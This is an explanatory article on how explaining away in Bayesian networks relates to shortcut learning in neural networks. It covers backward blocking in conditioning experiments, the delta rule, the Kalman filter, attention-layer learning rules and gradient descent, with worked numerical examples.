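# Explaining away and shortcut learning in neural networks

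## What explaining away and shortcut learning are

Explaining away is a pattern of reasoning in which finding that one possible cause of an event is present lowers belief in another possible cause. For example, a burglar or an earthquake can set off a house alarm. An owner who hears the alarm suspects a burglar, but thinks a burglar is less likely after hearing a radio report of an earthquake.

A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers, its weights, until its outputs match the answers supplied with the examples. In shortcut learning, the network reaches the right answers through a property that merely accompanies them in those examples, and it then fails when the property and the answer don't occur together. For example, a network trained on photographs of cows in meadows may identify cows by the grass.

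Explaining away and shortcut learning both involve dividing credit among candidates that account for the same observation. The owner of the alarm divides belief between a burglar and an earthquake, and training divides weight between the cow and the grass. If training worked the way the owner reasons, examples in which only the animal predicts the label "cow" would reduce the weight on the grass. Whether networks do this is a separate question from how much shortcut learning comes from a failure to do it, and the two questions rest on different evidence.

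### A collider and a worked example

The formal account of explaining away comes from Bayesian networks, diagrams in which nodes stand for uncertain events, arrows run from cause to effect, and each node carries the probabilities of its values given its causes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl devoted a section of *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988) to multiple causes and explaining away. A variable with two or more causes is called a collider because the arrows meet at it. Pearl explains in *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning* (2014) that two otherwise independent causes become dependent once someone learns the value of the collider or of anything further downstream. For example, rain and a sprinkler both wet a pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. Within a given season, whether it rained is independent of whether the sprinkler was on, but learning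 that the pavement is slippery makes them dependent.

Let A and B be independent causes, each with probability 0.1. Either one always produces the effect E, and nothing else does. E fails to occur only when both causes are absent, so the probability of E is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. Since A always produces E, the probability of A given E is 0.1 / 0.19, or about 0.53, and the same holds for B. If we then learn that B is present, the probability of A returns to 0.1, because B guarantees E by itself and E therefore gives no further information about A. If we learn instead that B is absent, A must have produced E, so the probability of A rises to 1.

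Explaining away is the drop in belief in A from 0.53 to 0.1. Belief in A does not fall below its starting point, because B is not evidence against A and only removes the support that E gave A.

### When the effect weakens, vanishes or reverses

The opposite pattern also exists. Wellman and Henrion (1993), in *Explaining 'explaining away'*, showed that confirming one cause can raise belief in another, and that a property of the way the causes interact, product synergy, determines which pattern is right. Henrion and Druzdzel (2013), in *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning*, a paper of 1990 that went online much later, had already given the exact condition. For two independent causes and an observed effect, explaining away occurs if and only if

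P(E | A and B) × P(E | neither) < P(E | A only) × P(E | B only).

In the example above, the left side is 1 × 0 and the right side is 1 × 1. If the two sides were equal, learning of one cause would not change belief in the other. If the left side were larger, learning of one cause would raise belief in the other.

The standard model of rival causes is the noisy-OR. Each cause has a causal strength, the probability that it produces the effect when it is present, and each succeeds or fails independently of the others. A "leak" is the probability that the effect occurs without any listed cause. With strengths s and t and leak l, the probability of the effect when both causes are present is 1 − (1 − s)(1 − t)(1 − l). *Search-based Methods to Bound Diagnostic Probabilities in Very Large Belief Nets* (2013) points out that noisy-OR causes satisfy the condition with or without a leak. This determines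 the direction of the change but not its size. The table repeats the calculation for several arrangements, always with a base rate of 0.1 for each cause.

| How the causes act | Belief in A after seeing E | After also finding B |
|---|---|---|
| Either one always suffices | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| Noisy-OR, each cause of strength 0.2, no leak | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| Either one suffices, but E also occurs in half of the cases with neither | 0.17 | 0.10 |
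| Each cause doubles the chance of E (from 0.1 to 0.2, or to 0.4 with both) | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| The chance of E is 0.9 with both causes and 0.1 otherwise | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Either one suffices, and A is present in 60% of cases with B | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| The same, but E also occurs in 10% of cases with neither | 0.44 | 0.60 |

Learning that B is present lowers belief in A less when the causes are weak. If B produces E only one time in five, its presence does not fully account for E. A frequent background cause also makes the fall smaller, because seeing E hardly raised belief in A to begin with. High base rates have the same effect. With two causes that each have a base rate of 0.9, belief in A would fall only from 0.91 to 0.90.

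Explaining away reverses when the causes must act together. In Henrion and Druzdzel's example, smoke may come from a fire, which needs both fuel and an ignition source. Someone who sees smoke and then finds fuel has more reason to believe there was an ignition source. Positive correlation between the causes works in the same direction, since finding B is then direct evidence for A. This evidence reduces the fall in A's probability in the sixth row of the table and outweighs it in the seventh.

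The effect also depends on what is observed about E. If E is known to be absent, noisy-OR causes stay independent, because the probability that E does not occur is the product of each cause's separate probability of failing to produce it. Agosta (2013) noted in *"Conditional Inter-Causally Independent" node distributions, a property of "noisy-or" models* that the link between causes disappears for certain states of the evidence.

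An unobserved cause can reverse explaining away. Druzdzel and Henrion (2013), in *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes*, a sequel from 1993, give an example with a third cause, X. When X is known to be present, the two sides of the condition are 0.59 and 0.64, and when it is known to be absent, they are 0 and 0.04. Explaining away holds in both cases. When X is unknown and has a 50% chance of being present, the sides are 0.30 and 0.25, and evidence for either of the original two causes now supports the other. This reversal cannot happen with noisy-OR causes, but it can with others.

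This affects how answers should be scored, because a person or program whose belief in A barely changes after learning of B may have failed to explain away, or may have reasoned correctly from a different assumption about how the causes work.

### Named causes, hidden units and weights

Explaining away can occur among the causes named in a problem. Henrion and Druzdzel describe a man who starts sneezing in a new acquaintance's house, either from a cold or from an allergy to a cat. In their example, the probability of a cold rises from a base rate of 0.08 to 0.52 when he sneezes. He then notices small paw prints, which suggest a cat, and the probability of a cold falls to about 0.27. Then a small dog barks in the next room. The dog accounts for the paw prints, so a cat and an allergy become less likely, and the probability of a cold rises to 0.44. A person or a model reading the story can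 estimate the probability at each step, and these estimates can be judged against the calculated values.

Explaining away can also occur among hidden units, the internal elements of a network whose values it must infer from its input. A University of Toronto teaching slide, *Explaining away*, gives the example of a house that jumps because either a truck hit it or there was an earthquake. Each cause unit has a bias of −10, so a standard logistic unit would be on in about 1 in 22,000 cases. The unit for the jump has a bias of −20 and receives +20 from each cause, so one cause alone gives it an even chance of being on. Given the jump, each cause has a probability of about one half. If the earthquake is also known to have happened, the truck's probability falls to about 1 in 11,000. A network that inferred each hidden unit separately would set both at one half. It would therefore assign a probability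 of one quarter to both events having happened and one quarter to neither, although both combinations are close to impossible.

Pearl and Russell (2010), in *Bayesian Networks*, an article first written around 2000, considered explaining away especially hard to model naturally in neural networks because it needs this coordination. Their claim concerned the networks of that period and does not cover every design. A product of experts, for example, multiplies together the probabilities given by several smaller models. Its hidden states are independent once the data are fixed, according to another Toronto slide, *Relationship to causal generative models*, so inference in such a model involves no explaining away.

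Explaining away can also occur among weights, where the rival explanations are claims about what predicts what. *Inferential Dependencies in Causal Inference* (Carroll, Cheng and Lu, 2012) describes how people who learn whether one cue causes an effect also draw conclusions about whether other cues cause it. Suppose an outcome equals w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where each x is 1 if a feature is present and 0 if it is not. Before any data, the weights are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The first example contains both features and has outcome 1, which fixes only the sum, w₁ + w₂ = 1. The best estimate of each weight is now 0.5, and their covariance is −0.5 because if one weight is higher, the other must be lower by the same amount. A later example contains only the first feature and also has outcome 1. This means w₁ must be 1, so w₂ must be 0, even though the second feature was absent from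 that example. Psychologists call this loss of credit by an absent cue backward blocking.

The observed outcome is the collider here, and the weights are its causes. Explaining away in weight space depends on the covariance between the weights, because the two estimates of 0.5 don't show that the weights must add up to 1. Networks with several layers have more dependencies. *Kalman Bayesian Neural Networks for Closed-form Online Learning* (2021), which treats training as a sequence of probability updates, notes that once the output is observed, weights also become dependent on the values of hidden units.

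### Shortcuts and core features

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more challenging conditions. A standard benchmark draws its test examples from the same source as its training examples, so features that accompanied a label in training also accompany it in the test. Only examples that differ systematically from the training data can reveal that a model relies on a shortcut.

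Suppose a classifier learns to recognize cows from photographs in which most of the cows stand on grass. The animal's shape is a core feature because it predicts the label "cow" both in the training photographs and where the classifier is meant to be used. Grass is a shortcut because it predicts the label in training and is easy to learn, but fails when a cow stands on a beach. The statistical link between grass and the label in the training photographs is a spurious correlation. Which features count as core depends on the intended use, so they can't be identified from the training photographs alone.

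Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two reasons why a network might use the grass. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label in the training data. If grass indicates the right label in 95 of 100 photographs, its predictivity is 0.95. Availability is how easily a given network can extract the feature and use it. Grass covers much of the picture in a nearly uniform colour, while a cow's outline changes with pose and angle, so grass can be less predictive than the outline but more available. A network that relies on grass more than its predictivity warrants departs from a purely statistical account of learning, which includes only predictivity.

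### Two failures that look alike

A classifier that relies on grass may have got there in either of two ways.

One is retained credit, in which a network fails to explain away a feature it has already learned. Suppose a network has learned both the animal and the grass, and later training examples show cows on beaches and empty meadows labelled "no cow". This evidence should remove the weight on the grass, as the second example did to w₂ in the calculation above, but the network leaves that weight unchanged.

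The other is crowding out. The grass accounts for so many of the labels, so early, that too little error remains for the network to learn the core feature, the animal. Hermann and colleagues cite theoretical work by Pezeshki and colleagues on training that captures only some of the predictive features. Crowding out resembles explaining away in its result, since one feature's success suppresses another, although here the wrong feature succeeds. The cause is different. In proper explaining away, a feature loses credit because the evidence favours a rival feature, whereas the grass gains credit because of its availability. If grass and cow always appeared together, a learner that went by the evidence alone would stay at 0.5 for each.

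Geirhos and colleagues give a clear example of a network relying on one feature and ignoring another that predicts the label equally well. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons in images where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. Shape and location both predicted the label perfectly, so the training data did not indicate which one the network was meant to use. When location stopped being informative, accuracy fell to chance. If the network had also learned to use shape, it would have kept some accuracy, so its output made no use of shape. The result does not show whether some internal unit had registered shape.

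Most observations are less decisive. For example, networks have labelled a green hillside without any animals as a herd of grazing sheep. This shows that the background has credit, but not whether the cause is retained credit or crowding out. The distinction still matters in practice, because stronger competition between features would help against retained credit but could worsen crowding out by enlarging the lead of whichever feature the network learns first.

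The comparison between features and causes is also limited, because burglars cause alarms, but a classifier's inputs are often effects of the label. A cow's outline appears in a picture because a cow was there. Hermann and colleagues build their artificial datasets this way, choosing the label first and generating both features from it. Other shortcuts are neither causes nor effects of the label. Geirhos and colleagues report a pneumonia classifier that recognised which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and used the difference in pneumonia rates between hospitals to make its predictions.

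Two effects of one cause do not explain each other away. Suppose cows and other subjects are equally common, and shape and grass each indicate the right label nine times in ten, with independent errors. Either clue alone gives odds of 9 to 1 for a cow, and both together give 81 to 1, so the best classifier uses both. The model's output is still a collider, because the model computes it from both weights whatever the causal order in the world. But evidence that shape predicts the label no longer implies that grass should have a weight of zero. Some weight on a shortcut therefore does not necessarily mean the model has failed, and Hermann and colleagues count as shortcut bias only reliance beyond that of a statistically optimal classifier.

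## Theory: learning rules that can and cannot reassign credit

### Blocking, overshadowing and backward blocking

Conditioning experiments are a simple case of the problem of dividing credit. An animal or a person repeatedly encounters cues, such as a light or a sound, followed by an outcome, such as food or a shock. The experimenter later presents one cue alone and measures how strongly the learner expects the outcome. For example, a thirsty rat that expects a shock stops licking its water tube, and a person can rate their expectation.

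*Explaining Away in Weight Space* (Dayan and Kakade, 2000) compares three procedures that pair two cues, one of them a sound, with one outcome and then test the sound alone.

| Procedure | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Response to the sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overshadowing (in their paper, "sharing") | Light and sound, then outcome | None | Moderate |
| Forward blocking | Light, then outcome | Light and sound, then outcome | Weak |
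| Backward blocking | Light and sound, then outcome | Light, then outcome | Weak |

In overshadowing, the sound gets less credit than it would have alone. In forward blocking, which the psychologist Leon Kamin described in the 1960s, the light already predicts the outcome when the sound joins it, so the sound gains little. Backward blocking reverses the two stages, so the sound loses credit in stage 2, while it is absent. This is the experimental counterpart of explaining away in weight space. Psychologists also use the wider term retrospective revaluation, which *Retrospective Revaluation* (Miller and Witnauer, 2015) defines as a change in the response to one cue after a change in the strength of a cue that used to accompany it.

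Experiments with people often present the cues as foods or symptoms. In the forward-blocking task of *Evidence of absence*, participants played a hospital inspector and rated foods from 1 (safe) to 9 (dangerous). Food A first caused poisoning on its own. Later, A and B together caused it, and so did a new pair, C and D. Blocking means rating B as less dangerous than D.

*Perceptual learning mechanisms with single-stimulus exposure* describes a backward version by the psychologist Gretchen Chapman. The pairs AB and CD both preceded the outcome. In a second stage, A appeared alone with the outcome, and C appeared alone without it. People rated B as a weaker predictor than D, though neither had appeared in the second stage. Because the outcome did not follow C alone, D is the only remaining candidate for the outcomes that followed CD. Some of the difference may therefore come from a rise in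 D's rating rather than a fall in B's.

Dayan and Kakade call backward blocking robust in people, and *Forward and backward blocking in statistical learning* also reports it in a task where people learn regularities through exposure. But blocking depends on what people believe about the outcome. In *Backward and forward blocking in human electrodermal conditioning*, coloured cues signalled a shock, and participants showed forward and backward blocking only if the instructions suggested that two such cues together would bring a double shock.

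A statistical learner's conclusions would also depend on this assumption, so a lack of blocking is not always an error. Suppose each cue starts with an even chance of being able to cause a shock. If shocks do not add up, a shock after both cues raises the sound's probability to two thirds, and finding that the light causes shocks only returns it to one half. If shocks do add up and the pair brought a single shock, the same finding lowers the sound's probability to zero, because the light accounts for the whole shock.

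Backward blocking is harder to find in animals. *Backward Blocking in First-Order Conditioning* (Urushihara and Miller, 2010) reports three experiments with rats confirming that it is difficult to obtain when the cues directly precede the shock. Denniston, Miller and Matute (1996), in *Biological Significance as a Determinant of Cue Competition*, tested one explanation, that a cue does not easily lose credit once it has signalled something important to the animal. They used procedures that kept the target cue's significance low during training. In one procedure, sensory preconditioning, the cues first accompany a harmless stimulus, which only later signals a shock. Rats do show backward blocking under such conditions.

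Even forward blocking is less certain than textbooks suggest. Maes and colleagues questioned its robustness after failing to replicate it 15 times. Seraganian (2022), in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, attributes the failures to features of their method, including their reliance on a single control procedure. Beckers, Miller and colleagues, in *Reasoning Rats*, found that forward blocking in rats is flexible and sensitive to the constraints of causal inference, which is hard to explain with a fixed learning rule. *Second-Order Conditioning and Conditioned Inhibition* cites an experiment by Vadillo and Matute in which people under time pressure showed the reverse effect, rating the target cue above the control cues. A learning rule therefore has to account for a range of results, and backward blocking distinguishes the rules most sharply.

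### Why the delta rule leaves an absent cue alone

In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that learning is proportional to prediction error, the gap between the outcome and what all the present cues together predicted. Their rule has the form of the delta rule, which Widrow and Hoff had published in engineering in 1960. For an outcome r and two cues x₁ and x₂, each 1 when present and 0 when absent, the change in the weight of cue i is

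α × xᵢ × (r − w₁x₁ − w₂x₂),

where α is the step size.

In one example, α is 0.5 and both weights start at 0. Light and sound together precede a reward of 1, so the error is 1 and both weights rise to 0.5. The light alone then precedes a reward of 1. The prediction is 0.5, so the error is 0.5 and the light's weight rises to 0.75. The sound's weight stays at 0.5 because its x is 0, which makes its change 0 whatever the error.

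If the stages are reversed, the light is trained alone first and reaches 0.5. When the sound is added, only half of the reward remains unpredicted, so the sound rises to 0.25 instead of 0.5. The delta rule therefore produces forward blocking, because the cues share an error, but it cannot produce backward blocking.

This limit applies when the paired trials have ended before the light-alone trials begin. If the two kinds of trial keep alternating, the sound can lose its credit. After the light-alone trial, the light's weight is 0.75 and the sound's is 0.5, so the prediction on the next paired trial is 1.25 for a reward of 1. The error is now negative, and because the sound is present, its weight falls to 0.375. Each further cycle multiplies that weight by 0.75, so it approaches 0. A network that trains repeatedly on a mixture of examples can therefore remove credit from a redundant feature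 using only the delta rule.

### The Kalman filter

Sutton suggested in 1992 that conditioning could follow the Kalman filter, a standard method of statistical estimation, and Dayan and Kakade extended his theory to backward blocking. The filter uses a joint probability distribution over all the weights instead of a single value for each weight.

The model assumes that the reward equals w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ plus random noise with variance τ², and that the true weights drift between trials by random amounts with variance σ². It represents current beliefs about the weights with a vector of means, w, and a covariance matrix, Σ. The diagonal of Σ holds the variance of each weight, and the off-diagonal entry holds their covariance.

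The update follows from a general property of normal distributions. If two quantities vary together and one becomes known, the best estimate of the other moves by their covariance, divided by the variance of the known quantity, times the surprise. Here the known quantity is the reward. Its covariance with the weights is Σx, and its variance is x·Σx + τ². The new estimates are therefore

w + Σx × (r − w·x) / (x·Σx + τ²),

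and the new covariance matrix is

Σ − (Σx)(Σx)ᵀ / (x·Σx + τ²) + σ²I,

where I is the identity matrix. The prediction error, r − w·x, is the same as in the delta rule. The difference lies in what multiplies it. The delta rule uses x, which is 0 for an absent cue, while the Kalman filter uses Σx, which need not be.

Suppose both weights start with mean 0, variance 1 and no covariance, the noise variance is 0.5, and there is no drift. On the first trial, light and sound precede a reward of 1. Both entries of Σx are 1, and the variance of the reward is 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, so each weight rises by 1 / 2.5 = 0.40. Each variance falls by 0.40, and the covariance becomes −0.40.

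On the second trial, the light alone precedes a reward of 1. The vector Σx is now the first column of the covariance matrix, 0.60 for the light and −0.40 for the sound. The error is 0.60 and the variance of the reward is 0.60 + 0.5 = 1.10. The light's weight therefore rises by 0.60 × 0.60 / 1.10 ≈ 0.33, and the sound's falls by 0.40 × 0.60 / 1.10 ≈ 0.22.

| | Light's weight | Sound's weight | Variance, light | Variance, sound | Covariance |
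|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After light and sound with reward | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.40 |
| After light alone with reward | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.45 | −0.18 |

As in the earlier example without noise, the sound loses credit because of the negative covariance.

Sutton's own version could not do this because he set every off-diagonal entry of Σ to zero to save computation. In the example, Σx on the second trial would be 0.60 for the light and 0 for the sound, so the light would still rise to 0.73 but the sound would stay at 0.40. His version keeps each cue's variance, so it still learns faster about uncertain cues, but tracking each cue's uncertainty separately is not enough to reassign credit.

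The saving matters for large networks. A million weights have about half a trillion distinct variances and covariances, against a million variances alone.

Without drift, the order of the trials does not affect the Kalman filter's final weights. Forward and backward blocking both end at 0.73 and 0.18, although backward blocking is harder to obtain in animals. In the filter, more light-alone trials also strengthen blocking, and five of them would bring the sound's weight down to 0.06. But *When more is less* (Pineño, Urushihara and colleagues, 2006) found that extensive further training with the blocking cue weakened backward blocking in rats. The filter shows what a learner could infer from these trials if its assumptions held, but it is at best an incomplete description of what rats do.

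### A network that learns the covariance

The matrix Σ is awkward for a neural network because it is a second set of quantities with its own update formula. Dayan and Kakade looked for a way to obtain it from the inputs. This formula contains the cues but not the reward, so the covariance between weights depends only on which cues have appeared together. A network could estimate it without information about outcomes.

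Their argument concerns the long run, when the uncertainty that drift adds on each trial balances the uncertainty that observation removes. Let Q be the matrix of average products of the cues, and let S be the average of Σ over many trials. The average reduction in uncertainty is roughly SQS divided by a single number, if one replaces the average of a ratio with the ratio of averages. Drift adds σ²I. Setting the two equal gives

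SQS ∝ I.

This is the condition for S to be a whitening matrix, which means that multiplying every input by S produces features that have the same average square and an average product of zero with each other. To check the approximation, Dayan and Kakade generated random inputs and computed the long-run average covariance. The off-diagonal elements of SQS, which should be zero, were about a tenth the size of the diagonal ones, even when the two cues were nearly identical.

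Suppose light and sound each have an average square of 1 and an average product of 0.8. The symmetric whitening matrix maps the input for light alone, (1, 0), to about (1.49, −0.75). Whitening thus gives opposite signs to cues that usually appear together when only one of them is present, as in the second trial of the Kalman example. Later work uses whitening as a remedy for shortcuts.

The network that Dayan and Kakade built has an input layer, a hidden layer with one unit per cue, and an output that predicts the reward. The hidden units first copy the input, and the network makes its prediction from this copy. Recurrent connections B among the hidden units then change their activity until it settles at (I − B)⁻¹x. A rule that Goodall published in 1960 adjusts B in proportion to −xy + I − B, where y is the settled activity. This rule is anti-Hebbian, meaning that it weakens connections between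 units that are active together, and on average it stops changing B when (I − B)⁻¹ whitens the inputs. The prediction weights follow the delta rule, except that the settled activity replaces x:

change in w ∝ (settled activity) × (r − w·x).

When the light appears alone, the settled activity of the sound's unit is negative, so a positive error lowers the sound's weight. The rule changes each weight in the right direction but not by the exact amount, because it omits the division by x·Σx + τ².

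In their simulation, light and sound together preceded a reward of 1 for 20 trials, and the light alone preceded it for another 20. Both weights grew towards 0.5 in the first stage. They separated sharply from trial 21, as the light's weight rose towards 1 and the sound's fell towards 0. An exact Kalman filter gave a qualitatively similar result. When Dayan and Kakade added noise to the representations of the cues, the network's weights closely matched those of the exact filter. These results show that a network with local learning rules can explain away in weight space. However, they come from a hand-built linear network with two cues, and do not show that a network trained for another purpose would develop the recurrent connections.

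Dayan and Kakade suggested that some animal procedures show no backward blocking because the recurrent connections between different senses may not exist everywhere in the brain. Without them, the network follows the ordinary delta rule. Gershman (2017), in *Dopamine, Inference, and Uncertainty*, proposed that the recurrent transformation occurs in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. Damage there abolishes sensory preconditioning in animals but leaves direct conditioning intact, and Gershman's model reproduces this pattern without its recurrent stage. The support is indirect because sensory preconditioning depends on a positive covariance between cues, while backward blocking depends on a negative one.

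### Other explanations of backward blocking

Several theories explain backward blocking without a covariance matrix. One, which Dayan and Kakade set out to replace, comes from Wagner's SOP model of conditioning. During the paired trials, the light comes to predict the sound. When the light later appears alone, the learner expects a sound that does not arrive, which weakens the sound's link to the reward. Dayan and Kakade objected that this account has no statistical basis, and that it is unclear how units signalling an expected but absent sound could weaken the connections of the ordinary sound units.

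Van Hamme and Wasserman modified the Rescorla-Wagner rule so that an absent cue's weight can change in the opposite direction to a present cue's. If an absent cue had the value −1 instead of 0, a light-alone trial with a positive error would lower the sound's weight. It would also lower the weight of every other absent cue, so the change must apply only to cues that have accompanied the light. Witnauer and Miller (2011), in *The role of within-compound associations in learning about absent cues*, extended the model to include the learned association between the two cues. That association plays a role like the off-diagonal entry of Σ, since both record that the cues appeared together.

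*Retrospective revaluation as simple associative learning* (Ghirlanda, 2005) keeps essentially the Rescorla-Wagner rule but changes how stimuli are represented. With a suitable representation and a careful analysis of what animals must tell apart, the model accounts for backward blocking. It can do so because the delta rule leaves a weight unchanged only when its input is exactly zero. A failure to reassign credit may therefore come from how a network encodes its inputs rather than from its learning rule.

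Other theories hold that the sound keeps its credit and that the effect arises at test. According to Miller and Matzel's comparator hypothesis, the response to the sound depends on how its association with the outcome compares with that of the light it was paired with. Further training strengthens the light's association and so reduces the response to the sound. The model in *A Memory-Based Account of Retrospective Revaluation* (Jamieson, Hannah and Crump, 2010) stores every trial as a separate trace. A test cue activates all the traces at once, and their sum gives the response. During training, the model also encodes unexpected features more strongly than expected ones. It reproduces backward blocking even though it has no weight for the sound that further training could reduce.

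The available experiments do not settle the matter. A thesis, *The importance of memory in retrospective revaluation learning*, compared a memory model of this kind with Ghirlanda's in two sets of experiments. The memory model, which predicted revaluation, matched participants' behaviour in one set, while Ghirlanda's model, which did not predict it, matched their behaviour in the other. Dayan and Kakade had already noted that there were too few precise measurements of backward blocking to choose between rules. The question is easier to answer for artificial networks because we can inspect their learning rules.

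### The same rules inside attention layers

A transformer, the design behind most language models, contains attention layers, which let each token (a word or part of a word) draw on earlier ones. Every token has two vectors, a key and a value, and the current token also has a query. In conditioning terms, the key is the set of cues on a trial, the value is the outcome, and the query is the cue at test.

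Linear attention is a simplified form of attention that stores a running sum of key-value products and multiplies it by the query. Some newer layers replace the sum with a learning rule. DeltaNet, for example, uses a delta rule to correct its stored associations at each token. These associations form while the model reads its input and are separate from the weights learned in training, so a layer's ability to reassign credit within a text is little evidence about whether training can remove a shortcut.

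Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, designed a layer, the mesa-layer, that refits all its associations at each token. It chooses the matrix Φ that minimises

The regularized loss is ½ × (sum of squared errors in predicting each value from its key) + ½ × penalty × (sum of the squared entries of Φ).

The layer does this by updating an inverse matrix with each new key, using a formula that matches the Kalman update of Σ without drift. The penalty corresponds to the noise variance divided by the initial variance of the weights, so a penalty of 0.5 gives exactly the Kalman estimates in the worked example.

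The table shows what each layer returns when the query is the sound alone, after the trials above. Every value is 1, the delta-rule layer has a step of 0.5, and the mesa-layer has a penalty of 0.5.

| Layer | Light and sound only | Light and sound, then light | Light, then light and sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain linear attention | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Delta-rule layer | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Mesa-layer | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

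Plain linear attention adds up every time the sound appeared with the value, so what it stored about the light doesn't affect its output. The delta-rule layer shows only forward blocking, while the mesa-layer shows both forward and backward blocking because it fits both trials together.

Qiao (2025), in *Attention as Conditioning*, proves that the DeltaNet update and the Rescorla-Wagner rule are the same equation, and derives how much forward blocking it produces. Qiao's blocking index is 1 minus the ratio of the response to the blocked cue to the response in a control condition, so 0 means no blocking and 1 means complete blocking. If the cues have separate representations and one is first trained alone for p trials, the index is 1 − (1 − α)ᵖ, where α is the learning rate. With α = 0.3 and eight trials, the index is 0.942. Simulations matched the formula at five learning rates, and plain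 linear attention had an index of exactly 0. When Qiao used overlapping representations and rescaled the pair's combined representation to the length of a single cue's, the index for the delta rule fell to 0.672.

These results follow from the equations, so Qiao also tested whether blocking still occurs in trained models. Qiao trained small models of one or two layers on random associations between cues and outcomes, and applied the blocking procedure only after training. One test presented the blocked cue together with another cue that had a different outcome, and measured how far the blocked cue shifted the answer away from that outcome. The blocking effect in single-layer models was 0.103 for the delta rule, 0.017 for plain linear attention and 0.014 for standard attention. A measure based on the direction of the output gave 0.084 for the delta rule and 0.002 for plain linear attention.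 Both measures show a larger effect for the delta rule than for plain linear attention, but the size of the effect depends on the measure, and the models were far smaller than any in practical use.

Qiao also tried a layer in which each cue has its own learning rate, set by its history of prediction errors. This did not improve accuracy, even on a task where some cues were more reliable than others. Like Sutton's separate variances, separate learning rates multiply the features of cues that are present, so they cannot lower the credit of an absent cue.

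Standard softmax attention has no exact counterpart among these learning rules. It keeps the earlier keys and values instead of accumulating associations in a fixed set of weights. It turns the match between the query and each key into proportions that add up to 1, then uses them to return a weighted average of the values. In the worked example both stored values are 1, so any query returns 1, even a cue that never appeared. Qiao therefore measured softmax attention's behaviour directly and found that it resembles plain linear attention with respect to blocking.

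A stack of layers may do better than one. Xu and Fang (2026), in *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout*, analysed a softmax layer that receives many examples of a linear relationship. Under their assumptions about the inputs, which include a stable and symmetrical distribution, a suitably configured layer gives each cue credit in proportion to its covariance with the outcome. The best linear predictor also multiplies by the inverse of the cues' covariance matrix, which a single layer does not do. As a rough illustration, putting the average products from the two trials above into the formulas gives the sound half as much credit as the light without the inverse and none with it.

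Xu and Fang show that further layers can supply the missing factor gradually, with each layer performing a step of gradient descent on the prediction error. Von Oswald and colleagues give a related construction for linear attention, and report that transformers trained on artificial sequences learned a similar procedure. The layers can reassign credit for the same reason that alternating trials can under the delta rule. Each layer has access to the earlier examples again, so once the light has gained credit, the pair's prediction is too high and the sound loses some. These results concern what layers can compute and what models learn from artificial data, so they don't establish how far large language models reassign credit in ordinary text.

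Recent designs build the Kalman filter into attention layers. *Kalman Linear Attention* (2026) replaces attention with the filter and weights past observations by their learned precision (inverse variance). *Gated KalmaNet* (2025) takes the whole past into account by solving a penalised least-squares problem like the mesa-layer's, and its designers had to deal with the numerical difficulty and heavy computation of the exact recursion. *Kalman Delta Networks* (2026) also starts from the exact update, which produces covariances between key features, but its practical version discards them after each token and keeps only the variances, essentially Sutton's simplification. In that version, if light and sound occupy separate key features, a later trial with light alone would leave the sound's credit unchanged.

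### Cues that never come apart

No rule in this section can separate the effects of two cues that always appear together. Suppose the light and the sound precede a reward of 1 on every trial, with the starting values used above and no drift. The Kalman estimates approach 0.5 each, both variances approach 0.5, and the covariance approaches −0.5. The variance of the sum of the weights therefore approaches 0. The variance of their difference stays at its starting value of 2, because no trial contains any information about the difference.

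If the weights can drift, uncertainty about the difference even grows during the paired trials. This happened in Dayan and Kakade's simulation, which is why they called backward blocking a pathological case. Whitening also fails, because no matrix can whiten two identical features.

The equal split comes from the starting assumptions, not the data. If the sound's weight began with a variance of 4 and the light's with a variance of 1, the estimates would approach 0.8 for the sound and 0.2 for the light. This split would predict the paired trials as well as the equal one. A delta rule with unequal step sizes would also produce an unequal split. In an image classifier, the more available of two equally predictive features may have a similar advantage.

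The covariance indicates which observation would help. After many paired trials, one trial with the light alone would halve the variance of the difference between the two weights, from 2 to 1, if the noise variance were 0.5. A reward of 1 on that trial would move the weights from 0.5 each to 0.75 for the light and 0.25 for the sound, and a reward of 0 would move them to 0.25 for the light and 0.75 for the sound.

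## Theory: why gradient descent settles on the easier feature

### Two redundant features of different size

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, repeatedly changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, which measures how wrong the outputs are. For a single linear layer with squared loss, each step is the delta rule averaged over the training examples. In the conditioning examples, every light and sound had the value 1 when present. But features in real inputs differ in size, and this alone is enough to make gradient descent divide credit unequally between them.

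Suppose every example has the label +1 or −1, and two features always have the same sign as the label. The first feature is +3 or −3, and the second is +1 or −1. The model's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights start at 0. Each step changes a weight in proportion to the error times its feature, so w₁ always moves three times as far as w₂. Because w₁ also multiplies a feature three times as large, the first feature contributes nine times as much to the output. With a step size of 0.05, the output for a positive example goes from 0 to 0.5 to 0.75 and approaches 1. The weights approach 0.3 and 0.1, so the larger feature supplies 90% of the output and the smaller one 10%.

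The same split would arise if the larger feature were nine equal pixels of grass and the smaller feature were one pixel of cow. Every pixel would get the same weight, so the grass would supply nine tenths of the output.

Weights of 1/3 and 0, or of 0 and 1, fit every example as well as this split does. Gradient descent from zero reaches the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. That sum is 0.10 for this split, 0.11 for the larger feature alone and 1 for the smaller feature alone. The larger size thus has the same effect as a larger starting variance in the Kalman filter.

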